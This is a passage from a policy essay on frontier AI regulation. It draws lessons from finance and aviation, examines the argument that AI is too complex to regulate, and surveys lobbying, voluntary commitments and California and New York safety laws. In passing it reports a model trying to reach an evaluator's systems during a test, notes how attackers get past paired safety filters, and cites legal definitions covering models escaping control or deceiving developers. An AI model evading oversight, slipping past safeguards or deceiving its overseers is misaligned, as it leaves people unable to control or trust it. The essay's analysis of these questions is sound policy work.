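These contracts were hard to understand, but regulators knew so little about them mainly because the law was weak. A month before the investment bank Lehman Brothers collapsed, the Federal Reserve Bank of New York was trying to find out what risks Lehman's derivatives posed to others. If the law had required the contracts to be reported, the New York Fed would already have known much of the answer. Regulators also failed to use the powers they had. The commission found that the Federal Reserve could have set stricter mortgage standards and that the Securities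 and Exchange Commission (SEC) could have required investment banks to hold more capital.

Private credit-rating agencies such as Moody's were supposed to judge the risk of mortgage securities, which banks created by bundling thousands of home loans and selling claims on the repayments. Many investors bought only securities with high ratings. The banks that issued the securities paid for the ratings and could switch agencies if they disliked the result. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission blamed the failures at Moody's on this pressure, flawed models, the pursuit of market share, too few staff and a lack of public oversight.

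The agencies' models greatly underestimated how many mortgages could fail together. As a simplified example, suppose a top-rated security loses money only if two groups of mortgages both fail, and each has a 1% chance of failing. If the groups are independent, the chance of a loss is 0.01%. If the same national fall in house prices would make both fail, the chance is 1%, a hundred times higher.

That is a technical error, but incentives again seem the main cause, because the agencies had little reason to look for it while the fees were coming in. The law was weak too, because government rules relied on the ratings while nobody supervised the companies that issued them. *Wall Street and the Financial Crisis*, a Senate investigation, found that the SEC first examined the major agencies in the summer of 2007, after mass downgrades had begun. Industry money doesn't always have this effect. Brokers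 pay for FINRA, which polices them, but they can't switch to a more lenient body.

Before 2008 many people believed that banks would avoid fatal risks out of self-preservation. Citigroup's chief executive told the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission that a large holding of highly rated mortgage securities would "not in any way have excited my attention".

The commission's Republican members dissented, and three of them argued that deregulation could not be the main explanation because countries with different rules also had housing bubbles and failing banks. This is a fair objection to blaming the whole crisis on American law, but it doesn't explain why AIG could sell so much protection without setting aside money to cover it.

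### How technology overtook the 1996 Telecommunications Act

A law can also fail because the technology changes. In Brookings' *Governing the AI transition* (2026), Tom Wheeler, who chaired the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) from 2013 to 2017, draws lessons for AI from the Telecommunications Act of 1996. Digital technology was letting telephone and cable companies offer each other's services, so Congress tried to make them compete. The FCC issued more than 100 rules and other decisions to carry out the plan. But the law did not address the emerging internet, and over time the industry consolidated into a few large companies again.

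The definitions in the Telecommunications Act of 1996 caused trouble for decades. The law allowed strict regulation of "telecommunications services" but not of "information services", and didn't clearly say which category included broadband. The FCC put cable broadband in the lightly regulated category in 2002, moved broadband to the strict one in 2015 under chairman Tom Wheeler, moved it back in 2017, and returned it to the strict one in 2024. In January 2025 a federal appeals court, citing *Loper Bright*, decided the question itself and chose the lighter category. An AI law that depended on a technical definition could also be reinterpreted repeatedly until a court settled its meaning.

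Wheeler concludes that governments should regulate how powerful companies behave instead of trying to predict the technology. An expert agency would first make the companies that control chips, cloud computing and models offer access on fair terms, even to competitors. It would then oversee safety and address other harms. Wheeler argues that the second step is impossible without the first, because nobody can audit a system they can't see. But he confuses access for competitors with access for inspectors. The FAA can examine Boeing's designs without showing them to Airbus. Safety rules would also be needed even with fair access, because a competitive market could still produce a dangerous model.

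### How far the comparison with AI holds

Aircraft and drugs have narrower purposes than frontier AI. The FAA certifies an airliner within stated operating limits, and the FDA weighs a drug's benefits against its side effects for particular illnesses. Nobody can weigh benefits against risks in the same way for a model that writes software, gives medical advice and might help a hacker. A regulator could instead ask for proof about one danger at a time, such as whether a model's safeguards stop it from helping to make a biological weapon. Agencies that already oversee hospitals and banks could handle ordinary uses of AI.

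AI companies also keep changing their products after release, and can retrain a model, alter its safeguards or connect it to new tools within days. Aircraft change more slowly, but aviation regulators have still not fully solved this problem. The Department of Transportation's Office of Inspector General still lists as open its recommendation to update the rule on changed aircraft. Medical devices offer a better example. Since 2022, American law has let the FDA approve a plan for future changes along with the device. The maker describes the updates it expects to make and how it will test them, and needs no new approval while it follows the plan. An AI regulator could use the same method for routine updates and require a fresh review when a model gains a dangerous new ability.

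Aviation regulators learned from many accidents. US airlines had 90 in 1960 alone, while frontier AI has had few disasters to study. Aviation accidents are now much rarer, so regulators also study near misses. The Flight Safety Foundation reports only 0.11 fatal accidents per million departures worldwide in 2025. Since 1976, NASA has run a confidential system through which American pilots and air traffic controllers report mistakes that could have caused a crash. AI has near misses as well, such as when a model tried to reach the UK AI Security Institute's evaluation systems during a test. Collecting reports of such incidents would help only with failures that give some warning.

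The lack of an agreed performance standard is a more serious difference, but aviation and nuclear regulators also started without one. They relied on engineering judgement and added numerical targets as they learned. The federal government began certifying aircraft in the 1920s, decades before the FAA adopted the one-in-a-billion figure. The NRC set numerical safety goals in 1986, almost 30 years after the first large American nuclear power plant opened.

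They could do this because engineers understood how parts fail. AI tests predict much less than crash tests do, so aviation's method of multiplying small probabilities is risky for AI. If a model has two safeguards and each misses one dangerous request in 100, together they should miss one in 10,000, but only if their failures are independent. An attacker can search for wording that gets past both, and two filters trained on similar examples may miss the same requests. An AI company that promised aircraft-like reliability based on this calculation would repeat the rating agencies' mistake.

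The lessons about incentives transfer to AI much better, because they don't depend on how the technology works. Companies should have to report unfavourable test results, which Boeing did not do in 2012. The people who check a product should not depend on its maker for their pay or their next contract. Employees also need a safe way to take concerns directly to the regulator. Some of Boeing's staff raised the right questions about MCAS years before the crashes, but the FAA never heard them.

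## Whose interests does the complexity argument serve?

Incentives did more than complexity to cause the Boeing and credit-rating failures, so the incentives behind the complexity argument matter too. Many critics of the AI industry say the argument shields AI companies from regulation. They reason that the companies benefit when there are no binding rules, that they have the expertise they say governments lack, and that accepting the argument leaves the decisions to them.

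Marietje Schaake, a former member of the European Parliament, made this case in a 2023 Financial Times column, *We need to keep CEOs away from AI regulation* (reposted by the website Today in the Markets). She writes that the head of JPMorgan "would be laughed out of the room" if he told Congress that financial products are too complex for lawmakers to understand, so banks should decide for themselves how to prevent money laundering.

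Regulators have accepted something close to the bank chief's argument before, which strengthens Schaake's warning. In 2004 the Securities and Exchange Commission let the largest American investment banks use their own mathematical models to calculate how much capital they needed, in return for joining a voluntary supervision programme. Four years later, after Bear Stearns had needed a rescue and Lehman Brothers had collapsed, the commission's chairman ended the programme and said that voluntary regulation did not work.

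Schaake also answers Eric Schmidt's claim that only the companies know enough. If that is true, she argues, the government's first job is to break their monopoly on the information.

### How well the shield argument holds up

Without a binding rule, a company can release a model when it likes, choose its own tests and keep bad results to itself. But having no rules can also hurt a company. In May 2026, Frazier and Rozenshtein warned in *AI Governance by Phone Call* that a government with no orderly process would respond to the next AI threat by improvising and overreaching. Less than three weeks later, the Commerce Department's letter forced Anthropic to withdraw two models.

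The claim about expertise is mostly true. An article in Tech Policy Press points out that outside auditors need data and computing power that private companies largely control. The companies are therefore responsible for some of the government's ignorance.

Companies can even build that ignorance into their products, according to *Anti-Regulatory AI* (Yew and Judge, 2025). The paper draws on the legal scholar Tim Wu, who described in 2003 how programmers designed file-sharing software to get around copyright law. It applies his idea to technologies that companies present as protecting the public, and distinguishes two ways these technologies can also weaken regulation.

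Technology can help companies avoid regulation by taking an activity outside the reach of an existing law or by making violations harder to detect. If a company encrypts messages so that even it can't read them, it can't give a government readable copies on demand. During consultations on the EU's AI Act, Google argued for prioritizing privacy-enhancing technologies, and said that doing so would make it hard to show compliance with the draft rules on datasets or to give regulators direct access to the data.

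The other is change, in which a technology influences future law. Yew and Judge's main example is the evaluation of AI models. In 2024 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the "nascency" of evaluation science was "a reason not to legislate too prescriptively, too early". A year earlier, OpenAI had also called the field "nascent" and suggested that governments help it mature. Yew and Judge think this way of talking establishes the industry as the technical authority and steers governments towards voluntary "if-then" commitments, in which a company promises to add certain protections if a model shows a certain dangerous ability.

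Yew and Judge do not argue that the technologies fail to protect people. Encryption does keep messages private, and evaluation science was immature in 2024. Their account is hard to test, because almost any safety method that a company develops before the law requires one could count as an attempt to influence the law. But they make a good case that a company can use a true statement about science to delay a rule.

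The remaining premise, that the argument leaves decisions with the companies, holds for Schmidt's 2023 version but not for every version. Tom Wheeler, the former FCC chairman, accepts part of the complexity argument but still wants an expert agency to oversee the companies. In his February 2026 essay for Brookings, he calls legislating in the middle of a technological change risky because lawmakers "tend to define tomorrow in terms of what is known today". Brookings' *The empty national AI policy framework* (2026), which Wheeler wrote with Bill Baer, a former head of antitrust enforcement at the Justice Department, criticizes the Trump administration's plan for never addressing the question "Who is in charge of those in charge?"

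### What the industry spends on influence

AI companies would have little reason to spend money lobbying governments if they believed governments could do nothing useful about AI. Washington lobbyists earned almost $130 million from AI-related work in 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Influence Spending Booms, Signaling Monumental Clashes Ahead*. Issue One's *Reeling From Major Lawsuit Losses, Big Tech Injects Huge Sums* (2026) reports that 11 technology and AI companies and their trade associations spent $20 million on lobbying in the first three months of 2026.

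Meta often spends the most. Its federal lobbying came to $7.1 million in the first quarter of 2026, according to Fortune (2026), but its spending has not grown steadily. Meta spent $5.8 million in the third quarter of 2025, according to Axios' *Meta tops spending again as AI lobbying heats up* (2025), and $5.9 million in the same quarter of 2026, according to Gold's *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (2026). Meta also lobbies about privacy, taxes and content moderation, so only part of this money concerns AI.

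Companies that specialise in frontier AI spend less on lobbying, but their budgets are growing much faster. The Norwegian news site Digi.no published Financial Times figures for the first half of 2026 in *KI-gigantene pøser ut penger på lobbyvirksomhet*.

| Company | Federal lobbying, January to June 2026 | Compared with earlier years |
|---|---|---|
| Google | About $6.5 million | About the same |
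| Microsoft | About $5 million | About the same |
| Anthropic | $3.53 million | Nearly tripled |
| OpenAI | $2.22 million | Nearly doubled |

Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026) found that AI companies, executives and investors had given more than $180 million to political groups ahead of the November midterms, about 30 times what Anthropic and OpenAI together spent on lobbying in the first half of the year. The center, which campaigns for stricter rules on political money, compares this to the cryptocurrency industry's heavy spending on elections to fend off regulation.

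These figures show that the companies care about the rules, but they don't show which rules the companies want. Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026) reported that Anthropic's lobbying in the second quarter covered export controls, cybersecurity and AI safety standards, and a company can lobby for a safety standard as well as against one. The election money went to opposing sides. Investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz and OpenAI president Greg Brockman backed Leading the Future, a group that wants light federal rules and has attacked a New York legislator who wrote an AI safety bill. Anthropic gave $20 million to a rival group that supports candidates who favour stronger safeguards. Adding the two sides' money together overstates how much the industry spent against regulation.

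### How the companies responded to SB 1047

California's SB 1047 tested companies that had said they wanted regulation. The bill, which the state legislature passed in August 2024, applied only to models that cost more than $100 million to train and used more than a set amount of computation. Their developers would have had to:

- take reasonable care to prevent catastrophes such as mass deaths
- publish a safety plan
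- be able to shut the model down
- hire an outside auditor every year
- report safety incidents within 72 hours
- refrain from punishing employees who raised concerns

OpenAI opposed the bill. Sam Altman had told the Senate in May 2023 that regulation was "essential". The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, notes that the company was lobbying against a modest safety law fifteen months later. OpenAI's letter to the bill's author said that the federal government should handle such risks and that the bill could drive engineers out of California, reasons that have little to do with whether lawmakers understand AI.

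Anthropic declined to support the first version of the bill and asked for changes. Legislators dropped a planned state agency and limited the attorney general's power to sue before any harm had occurred. Anthropic then told Governor Gavin Newsom in a letter that the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs", but that "we are not certain of this". The AI Now Institute calls this foot-dragging. A company with real objections would also do this once the legislature had met some of them, so the letter fits either explanation. The amendments left the state with less power over Anthropic than it would have had under the original bill.

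Eight Democratic members of Congress also opposed the bill, citing the effect on California's "innovation economy". Newsom vetoed it in September 2024, objecting that it covered only the largest and most expensive models when smaller ones might be just as dangerous. Elon Musk, whose company xAI would have had to comply, had publicly supported the bill.

### The phone calls to President Trump

On May 21, 2026, President Trump was due to sign an executive order on AI and cybersecurity. The White House called off the ceremony about three hours beforehand, when some invited executives were already flying to Washington. According to Frazier and Rozenshtein, David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, had phoned the president that morning. Semafor reported that Musk and Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, had also helped persuade the White House to stop the order, while OpenAI supported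 it.

The leaked draft, like the order Trump later signed on June 2, made the review of new models voluntary and ruled out mandatory licensing, but it allowed reviews of up to 90 days, compared with 30 in the order. Sacks reportedly warned that a voluntary system could become a licensing regime and give China the lead. Frazier and Rozenshtein, who supported the order, concede that a 90-day wait is a real drawback and that officials could use early access to favour some companies over others.

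Sacks predicted that voluntary review would not stay voluntary, and he was partly right, since by August critics on both left and right were describing a de facto licensing system. But doubt about government expertise does little to explain his objection, because if officials can't judge a model, a company can decline a review that the law does not require.

In the week of August 17, Zuckerberg and Trump spoke by phone about a proposed national body to test advanced models before release. The Next Web's *Washington's two AI regulator options are both industry-run* (2026) summarises a Politico report on the call. A senior White House official told Politico that Zuckerberg had opposed the plan. Another person familiar with the call said that Trump had made it, and that Zuckerberg did not ask him to change his position but wanted any appointees to share the president's light-touch approach.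 Meta declined to comment.

In both accounts, Zuckerberg sought a weaker regulator, but they differ on whether he wanted any regulator at all. His public reason was that delaying a model by even a month would "add significant risk to American leadership" over China. This is the argument that AI is too important to slow down, and it does not depend on officials being ignorant.

The call did not end the proposal, and Zuckerberg's influence is clearer in what followed. In September the White House and the industry agreed on an AI pact. *How Zuckerberg shaped Trump’s AI industry pledge* (Gold, 2026) traces the idea to a conversation involving Zuckerberg. Wheeler (2026), in *Trump’s ‘morally binding’ AI pact is not enough*, objects that the pact leaves the companies free to define their own oversight. Very few people can take their objections directly to the president after officials have spent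 months on a plan. Zuckerberg has this advantage whether or not he believes what he says about China.

### When company leaders asked for regulation

The events of summer 2026 count against the shield argument. By mid-July Amodei, Altman and Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, had each published a proposal for outsiders to examine frontier models before release. Axios' *AI godfathers converge on regulations* reported that Amodei wanted a federal agency that could block a release, Hassabis wanted an industry-funded body under federal supervision, and Altman wanted an international forum led by the United States. Two years earlier, Amodei had warned against legislating too prescriptively, but Anthropic now wanted the federal government to have more power over its products than SB 1047 would have given California.

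Companies can have an honest reason to ask for rules that bind them. An article in Lawfare describes AI risk as a collective action problem, in which each company does what makes sense for itself and all end up worse off. Suppose two companies both want to spend an extra month testing their models. If only one does, it may lose customers to the other, so neither does. A law that makes both wait removes this disadvantage. A company in this position can sincerely support regulation and still refuse to slow down alone, which looks like hypocrisy from outside.

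Less flattering explanations are also possible. An article by CEPA, a Washington think tank, predicted that AI developers would prefer no new rules but might accept self-regulation as "the lesser of two evils". Google's position fits this prediction fairly well. In June, Walker's *Read our white paper on a pragmatic approach to AI governance* (2026) proposed an industry-backed organisation to set standards and check "independent, voluntary audits". The Next Web noted in September that none of the largest AI companies had openly endorsed or opposed the regulator that the White House was considering, although an Anthropic co-founder had praised the idea in July. A company risks much less by supporting regulation in an essay than by supporting a particular body with the power to punish it.

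### How regulation can protect the companies it governs

Regulatory capture, in which an industry bends a rule or regulator towards its own interests, can produce more regulation as well as less. The economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that industries often seek regulation because it can keep competitors out. American aviation is an example. The FAA made flying safer, but a separate agency, the Civil Aeronautics Board, decided which airlines could fly which routes. Between 1950 and 1974 the board received 79 applications from companies that wanted to start scheduled domestic service, and approved none.

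A rule can shut out small companies without anyone intending it, because much of the cost of compliance is the same for companies of any size. If a safety certificate costs $10 million, a company with $20 billion in revenue pays 0.05% of its revenue, while a start-up with $50 million pays 20%. Axios points out that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic already have the lawyers, security teams and government contacts that a complicated certification process would require. Most start-ups and open-source developers lack these resources.

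Capture can therefore make a rule too weak or too strict. An industry that influences its regulator may get tests that every model passes, or expensive tests that only the largest companies can afford. Critics should say which of these they expect. If they treat both opposition to rules and support for them as proof of self-interest, nothing a company does could count against their theory.

A threshold can remove much of the barrier to entry. SB 1047 would not have applied to a start-up whose model cost $5 million to train, and the 2026 proposals also cover only the most capable models. The barrier then remains only for the few companies trying to catch up with the frontier, which can usually afford lawyers. It would still be a problem for a developer that reaches the frontier cheaply, or for one that publishes its weights and can't promise to control what happens afterwards.

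Small companies don't always oppose regulation of the large ones. During the debate over the EU's AI Act, the law professor Georg Ringe told Fortune (2023) that start-ups would bear most of the burden. But the European DIGITAL SME Alliance, which has 45,000 business members, wanted rules for foundation models, the general-purpose models on which other companies build their products. The large American companies opposed such rules, as did Europe's Mistral AI and Aleph Alpha. Former Estonian president Kersti Kaljulaid made the case for the rules in TIME, explaining that if the law doesn't hold a model's developer responsible for its faults, the cost falls on the small companies that use the model and can't change it. Both views can be right, because a start-up that trains a large model and one that buys access to it have different interests.

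### Why a motive does not refute an argument

Even if the shield argument is correct and AI companies talk about complexity only to avoid regulation, AI might still be too complex to regulate. A claim can be true even when the speaker has a self-interested reason to make it, as when a tobacco company says that a competitor's cigarettes cause cancer.

The motive does affect how much weight the company's word deserves. Probability theory makes this precise. Let C be the claim that governments can't regulate AI well, and S the event that a company says so. The odds of C after hearing the company are

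odds after S = odds before S × P(S if C is true) / P(S if C is false)

If a company would say AI is too complex to regulate 90% of the time whether or not that was true, the ratio of the two probabilities is 0.9/0.9, or 1. The odds that the claim is true stay the same, so the company's statement is not evidence for or against it. A statement carries more weight when it goes against the company's interests. If a company would admit a serious flaw in its product 30% of the time when the flaw exists and 3% of the time when it doesn't, an admission multiplies the odds that the flaw exists by ten.

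Anyone who distrusts the companies can therefore ignore what they say about complexity and look at other evidence, much of it from people with nothing to sell. University researchers wrote *Beyond Benchmarks*, and government auditors documented how federal agencies struggled to buy AI. The scientific claim about testing does not depend on AI companies endorsing it. Schmidt's conclusion that the companies should set the boundaries is easier to challenge because it relies on trusting their judgement, and their interest in the outcome is a good reason to doubt that judgement.

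### Regulators, testers and campaigners have interests too

Officials may want larger budgets and more authority, and they tend to get more blame for an accident than for a useful product that never appears. They may also want a job in the industry. Dean Ball, who wrote the administration's 2025 AI Action Plan, was due to join OpenAI in July 2026. In June, The Next Web (2026) quoted him as saying that the government's concerns about Anthropic's models were "100 percent legitimate" but that the government was probably overreacting. This may well have been his honest opinion, but his upcoming job is relevant when judging it.

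Evaluators gain customers if the law requires evaluations, and many also depend on the companies they examine. The AI Now Institute criticises the American and British testing institutes for developing standards with companies such as Anthropic and Scale AI. In February 2025 Scale AI, which sells training data to AI developers, announced that the American institute had chosen it as an outside evaluator. Four months later, Meta bought nearly half of Scale AI.

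Campaigners and think tanks need donations and attention, and alarm can bring in both. They also compete with one another. The AI Now Institute argues that fears of human extinction have drawn attention away from the harm AI does today, which is the institute's main concern. Wheeler and Baer disclose in their essay that Google, Amazon and Meta give money to Brookings. They attack the companies in the essay, so the donations evidently did not dictate its conclusion. But they have a book coming out about the power of technology companies, and Wheeler is recommending the kind of agency he used to run.

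### How to tell self-interest from sincere doubt

People who sincerely doubt that governments understand AI should object much more to rules that require technical judgement, such as a limit on how dangerous a model may be, than to rules that require little. A legislator needs no knowledge of neural networks to forbid a company from firing an engineer who reports a failed test, or to make it report a break-in within three days. If a company fights these simpler rules as hard as the technical ones, the government's lack of expertise is unlikely to be its main reason.

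SB 1047 is an imperfect test of this because it combined both kinds of rule. OpenAI could have opposed the vague duty of "reasonable care" without objecting to protection for whistleblowers. California separated the two to some extent in 2025, when it passed a narrower law that relies mostly on publication, incident reports and whistleblower protection. Anthropic endorsed it. OpenAI asked the state to treat companies as compliant if they had signed certain federal or European agreements, and several technology trade groups opposed the bill.

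Another sign is whether a company's reasons stay the same when circumstances change. In 2024 OpenAI said that frontier safety was a matter for the federal government. In 2026 Semafor reported that the company was pushing for state laws, with the White House's approval. Congress had passed no general AI safety law in between, which is a legitimate reason to try the states. The company may also have wanted to write those laws before somebody else did. The change of position is weaker evidence of its motives than what the laws contain, particularly whether they impose duties that OpenAI does not already meet.

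A company that calls evaluation science too immature for binding rules should be able to say what results would change its position, and should give outside researchers the access they need to produce them. It should apply the same doubt to its own release decisions. Schaake complained in 2023 that executives had signed a warning about human extinction and then carried on as before. Anthropic's decision in April 2026 to limit Mythos to selected organisations is a partial exception, because the company gave up sales over a danger it had found itself.

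## What do voluntary commitments and disclosure laws achieve?

The mildest forms of oversight leave most decisions to AI companies. In a voluntary commitment, a company promises to follow certain safety practices. A disclosure law makes it publish its safety plans and report serious incidents. Neither requires officials to decide whether a model is safe, so even a government that doubts its own expertise can use them.

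### What the companies have promised

Most large frontier developers have signed at least one of three sets of promises.

| | Seoul commitments (May 2024) | White House Joint Commitment (September 2026) | Paris Call (November 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who signed | 16 companies at first, including Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and China's Zhipu | Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI | Governments including France, Canada and the UK; companies including Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI |
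| Main promise | Publish a safety framework and stay within its risk limits | Set up internal controls and have them audited | Disclose known risks, be able to shut models down and share warnings |
| Who checks | Nobody in particular | An internal team, an outside auditor and a board committee | National authorities, and outside evaluators "where appropriate" |
| Penalty for a breach | None | None | None |

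The Seoul commitments are the strictest on paper. Under the UK and Republic of Korea governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), each company agreed to set thresholds at which a model's risks would be intolerable. It promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if it couldn't keep the risks below those thresholds. But each company chose its own thresholds and could change its approach later if it publicly explained why.

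The Joint Commitment is the pact that followed Mark Zuckerberg's August phone call with President Trump. In *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, Mascellino (2026) describes its four layers. Each company monitors a model's abilities and alignment during training and use, an internal team checks that this monitoring works, an independent outsider audits it, and a board committee receives all the reports. In *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord*, Deutscher (2026) notes that the six companies already followed several of these practices.

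Trump defended this self-policing with a version of the complexity argument. In *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, Duball quotes him as saying that the models are "very complex" and that it is "very hard" to have somebody "get into these models". Yet the pact relies on an outside auditor to check the companies' controls. If an auditor hired by a company can do that, an equally skilled government auditor could too.

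Governments also signed the Paris Call, and the list of signatories has since changed. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) named six governments and ten companies on November 9. A day later, the Dutch government's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) named nine of each. Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call*, points out that the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign, and that the French safety group CeSIA considers the declaration too weak.

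The wording supports CeSIA's view. Developers agree to support independent evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk", which leaves each company to judge when that is. Everyone promises "strict compliance" with safety standards that national authorities have set or recognised, but this adds little in countries whose authorities haven't set or recognised any. The promise to be able to shut down any model under the company's control, even during training, is much more concrete. An inspector could ask for a demonstration without knowing how the model works, but the declaration doesn't provide for inspections.

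In December, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia made further promises by signing the ten Dumfries House Principles, which grew out of a meeting with King Charles, according to LaCasse in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*.

### How well companies kept earlier promises

Developers' record on voluntary commitments was already mixed before the Seoul summit. At a British summit in November 2023, four developers agreed to let governments test their models before release. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit* cites a Politico report that, by late April 2024, three of the four had not yet given the UK's AI Safety Institute pre-release access.

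Wang, Huang, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, scored 16 companies on eight promises made to the Biden administration. They broke each promise into specific actions and looked for public evidence that each company had taken them. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, but the average was just over 50%. The companies did worst on protecting their models' weights, where the average was 17% and 11 companies scored zero.

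Because the study counted only public evidence, a company that guarded its weights well but said nothing about it would have scored zero. Companies have good reasons not to describe their security in detail, so the 17% probably understates what they do, though it does show how little an outsider can verify.

The Seoul commitments produced more documentation than the earlier promises. Stelling, Murray, Campos and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, found that 12 companies had published a framework, including ten of the original 16 signatories. The frameworks were due by the Paris summit of February 2025. RUSI's *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?* reports that presentations about them took place in hotels away from the main event.

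Stelling and colleagues graded the 12 frameworks on 65 criteria taken from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The scores ranged from 8% to 35%. A company that matched the best of the 12 on every criterion would still have scored only 52%. The criteria go beyond what the companies had promised in Seoul, so a low score doesn't prove that a company broke its promise. But the study also found that companies generally failed to say which AI abilities would make them pause development, even though specifying this was close to the centre of what they had promised.

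The Seoul commitments include no procedure for deciding whether a company has broken them. Google appeared to break them when it released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025, calling it experimental, and did not publish a safety report on it until weeks later. In August, 60 British parliamentarians signed an open letter accusing Google of breaking the commitments. Google said it was honouring them. Without a procedure to settle the dispute, the critics could do little more than write the letter.

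### Which companies the state laws cover

California turned some of these promises into law with *California Senate Bill 53* (SB 53) in September 2025, a year after Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047. SB 53 took effect in January 2026. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* calls it the first state statute aimed specifically at frontier AI safety. New York followed with the *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, which takes effect in January 2027.

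Both laws apply to developers who train a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 computing operations, including any later fine-tuning. About 30,000 Nvidia H100 chips running at 40% of their top speed could do that many in three months. The main duties fall only on "large" developers, which also had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. New York originally defined large developers by computing power, but Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* explains that an amendment narrowed the group by switching to revenue.

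A small company could still train a dangerous model. California's legislature acknowledged this in the law and said it might need to legislate again. It also told the state's Department of Technology to recommend updates to the definitions every year from 2027. This should help with the pacing problem, although the legislature would still have to adopt the updates.

### What a safety framework must contain

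A large developer has to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk. Both laws define catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The definition covers only cases where the model gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, commits a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escapes its developer's or user's control.

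This narrow definition would probably exclude the bombing plans that government auditors obtained from chatbots in 2026, because conventional bombs aren't on the list and a person would carry out the attack.

The framework must cover ten topics:

- how the company uses national, international and industry standards
- the thresholds it uses to decide whether a model could pose a catastrophic risk
- the protections it applies when a model might
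- how it reviews those protections before releasing a model or using it widely inside the company
- how it uses outside assessors
- when it updates the framework
- how it secures the weights of unreleased models
- how it identifies and responds to safety incidents
- how its internal governance makes sure that all this happens
- how it manages the risks of using its own models internally, including models that get around oversight

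With each new frontier model, a large developer must also publish a summary of its risk assessments, their results and the role of any outside evaluators. The summary is due by the time the model is released, so a delay like Google's in 2025 could now be illegal. Calling a model "experimental" might still justify a delay, because the laws don't count sharing a model mainly for development or evaluation as a release. Companies can redact trade secrets and security details if they explain the redactions and keep the full text for five years.

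A large developer's most important duty is to comply with its own framework. Under the Seoul commitments, a company that ignored its framework risked only embarrassment, but in California the attorney general can now sue it.

### Incidents, whistleblowers and penalties

| | SB 53 (California) | RAISE Act (New York) |
|---|---|---|
| Deadline for reporting a critical safety incident | 15 days after discovering it | 72 hours after concluding, or having good reason to believe, that it happened |
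| Deadline if death or serious injury is imminent | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Who receives ordinary reports | Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services |
| Whistleblower protection | For staff who work on these risks | None in the act |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
| First public summary of incidents | From January 2027 | From January 2028 |

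Both laws define a critical safety incident as harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised, a loss of control that injures or kills somebody, or tampering with or theft of a model's weights that leads to injury or death. They also count a model deceiving its developer to get around controls if this shows a materially higher catastrophic risk, unless it happened in a test designed to provoke such behaviour.

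Only the rule on deception requires developers to report near misses. If a foreign government stole a frontier model's weights and nobody was hurt, neither law would normally require the developer to report the theft. Aviation regulators learned a great deal from near misses, and requiring AI developers to report more of them would place little burden on companies. Large developers must, however, send the state a summary of the risks from their internal use of models, normally every three months, which could reveal some dangers before anyone is harmed.

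SB 53 protects employees whose job is to assess or manage catastrophic risks. A company can't punish them for telling the attorney general, federal authorities or certain colleagues about a catastrophic danger or a breach of the law. If an employee sues and shows that such a disclosure contributed to a dismissal, the company must prove by "clear and convincing evidence" that it would have dismissed the person anyway. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and give monthly updates to anyone who reports through it. These rules don't protect disclosures to journalists, and employees in other roles have to rely on California's general whistleblower law.

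New York's final act is weaker in this respect. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* reports that it leaves out the whistleblower protection and outside audits of earlier drafts. The act does add a kind of registration, which requires large developers to tell the state who owns them and whom to contact, and to pay the new office's costs. The office can also write rules, according to Pozza, Scott and White's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, so it could add detail without a new statute.

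The penalties are small. A fine of $1 million is at most 0.2% of a large developer's annual revenue, and 0.005% for a company with revenue of $20 billion. Smaller frontier developers must also report incidents, but the penalty sections of both laws apply only to large developers.

### How much expertise the state still needs

Much of the complexity argument does not apply to these laws, because it takes little technical knowledge to check that a framework covers all ten topics or that a report arrived on time. New York's legislature first passed a version that banned the release of any model creating an "unreasonable risk of critical harm". Enforcing that would have required the state to judge the model itself, but the final act dropped the ban.

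Deciding whether a company followed its framework still takes some technical judgement. In February 2026, Fortune reported that a watchdog group, the Midas Project, had accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 with its GPT-5.3-Codex model. OpenAI had rated the model's hacking ability as high, and the group said OpenAI's framework therefore required safeguards that the company had not applied. OpenAI replied that the wording was ambiguous and that the framework required those safeguards only if the model could also work on its own for long periods, which the company did not think it could.

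To settle this dispute, a court would have to interpret OpenAI's text and perhaps assess the model's autonomy. That is still easier than deciding whether the model is safe, because the question is narrower, the company wrote the standard, and both sides can call experts. Judges handle disputes about technical contracts in much the same way.

### Why a weak plan can satisfy the law

A company can comply with SB 53 by publishing a poor plan and following it. The law requires a framework to describe how the company "approaches" each topic, and New York's law requires a description "in detail", but neither sets a minimum level of safety. A company could write that it consults outside assessors when its managers see fit, and nobody could easily show that it had failed to follow its plan.

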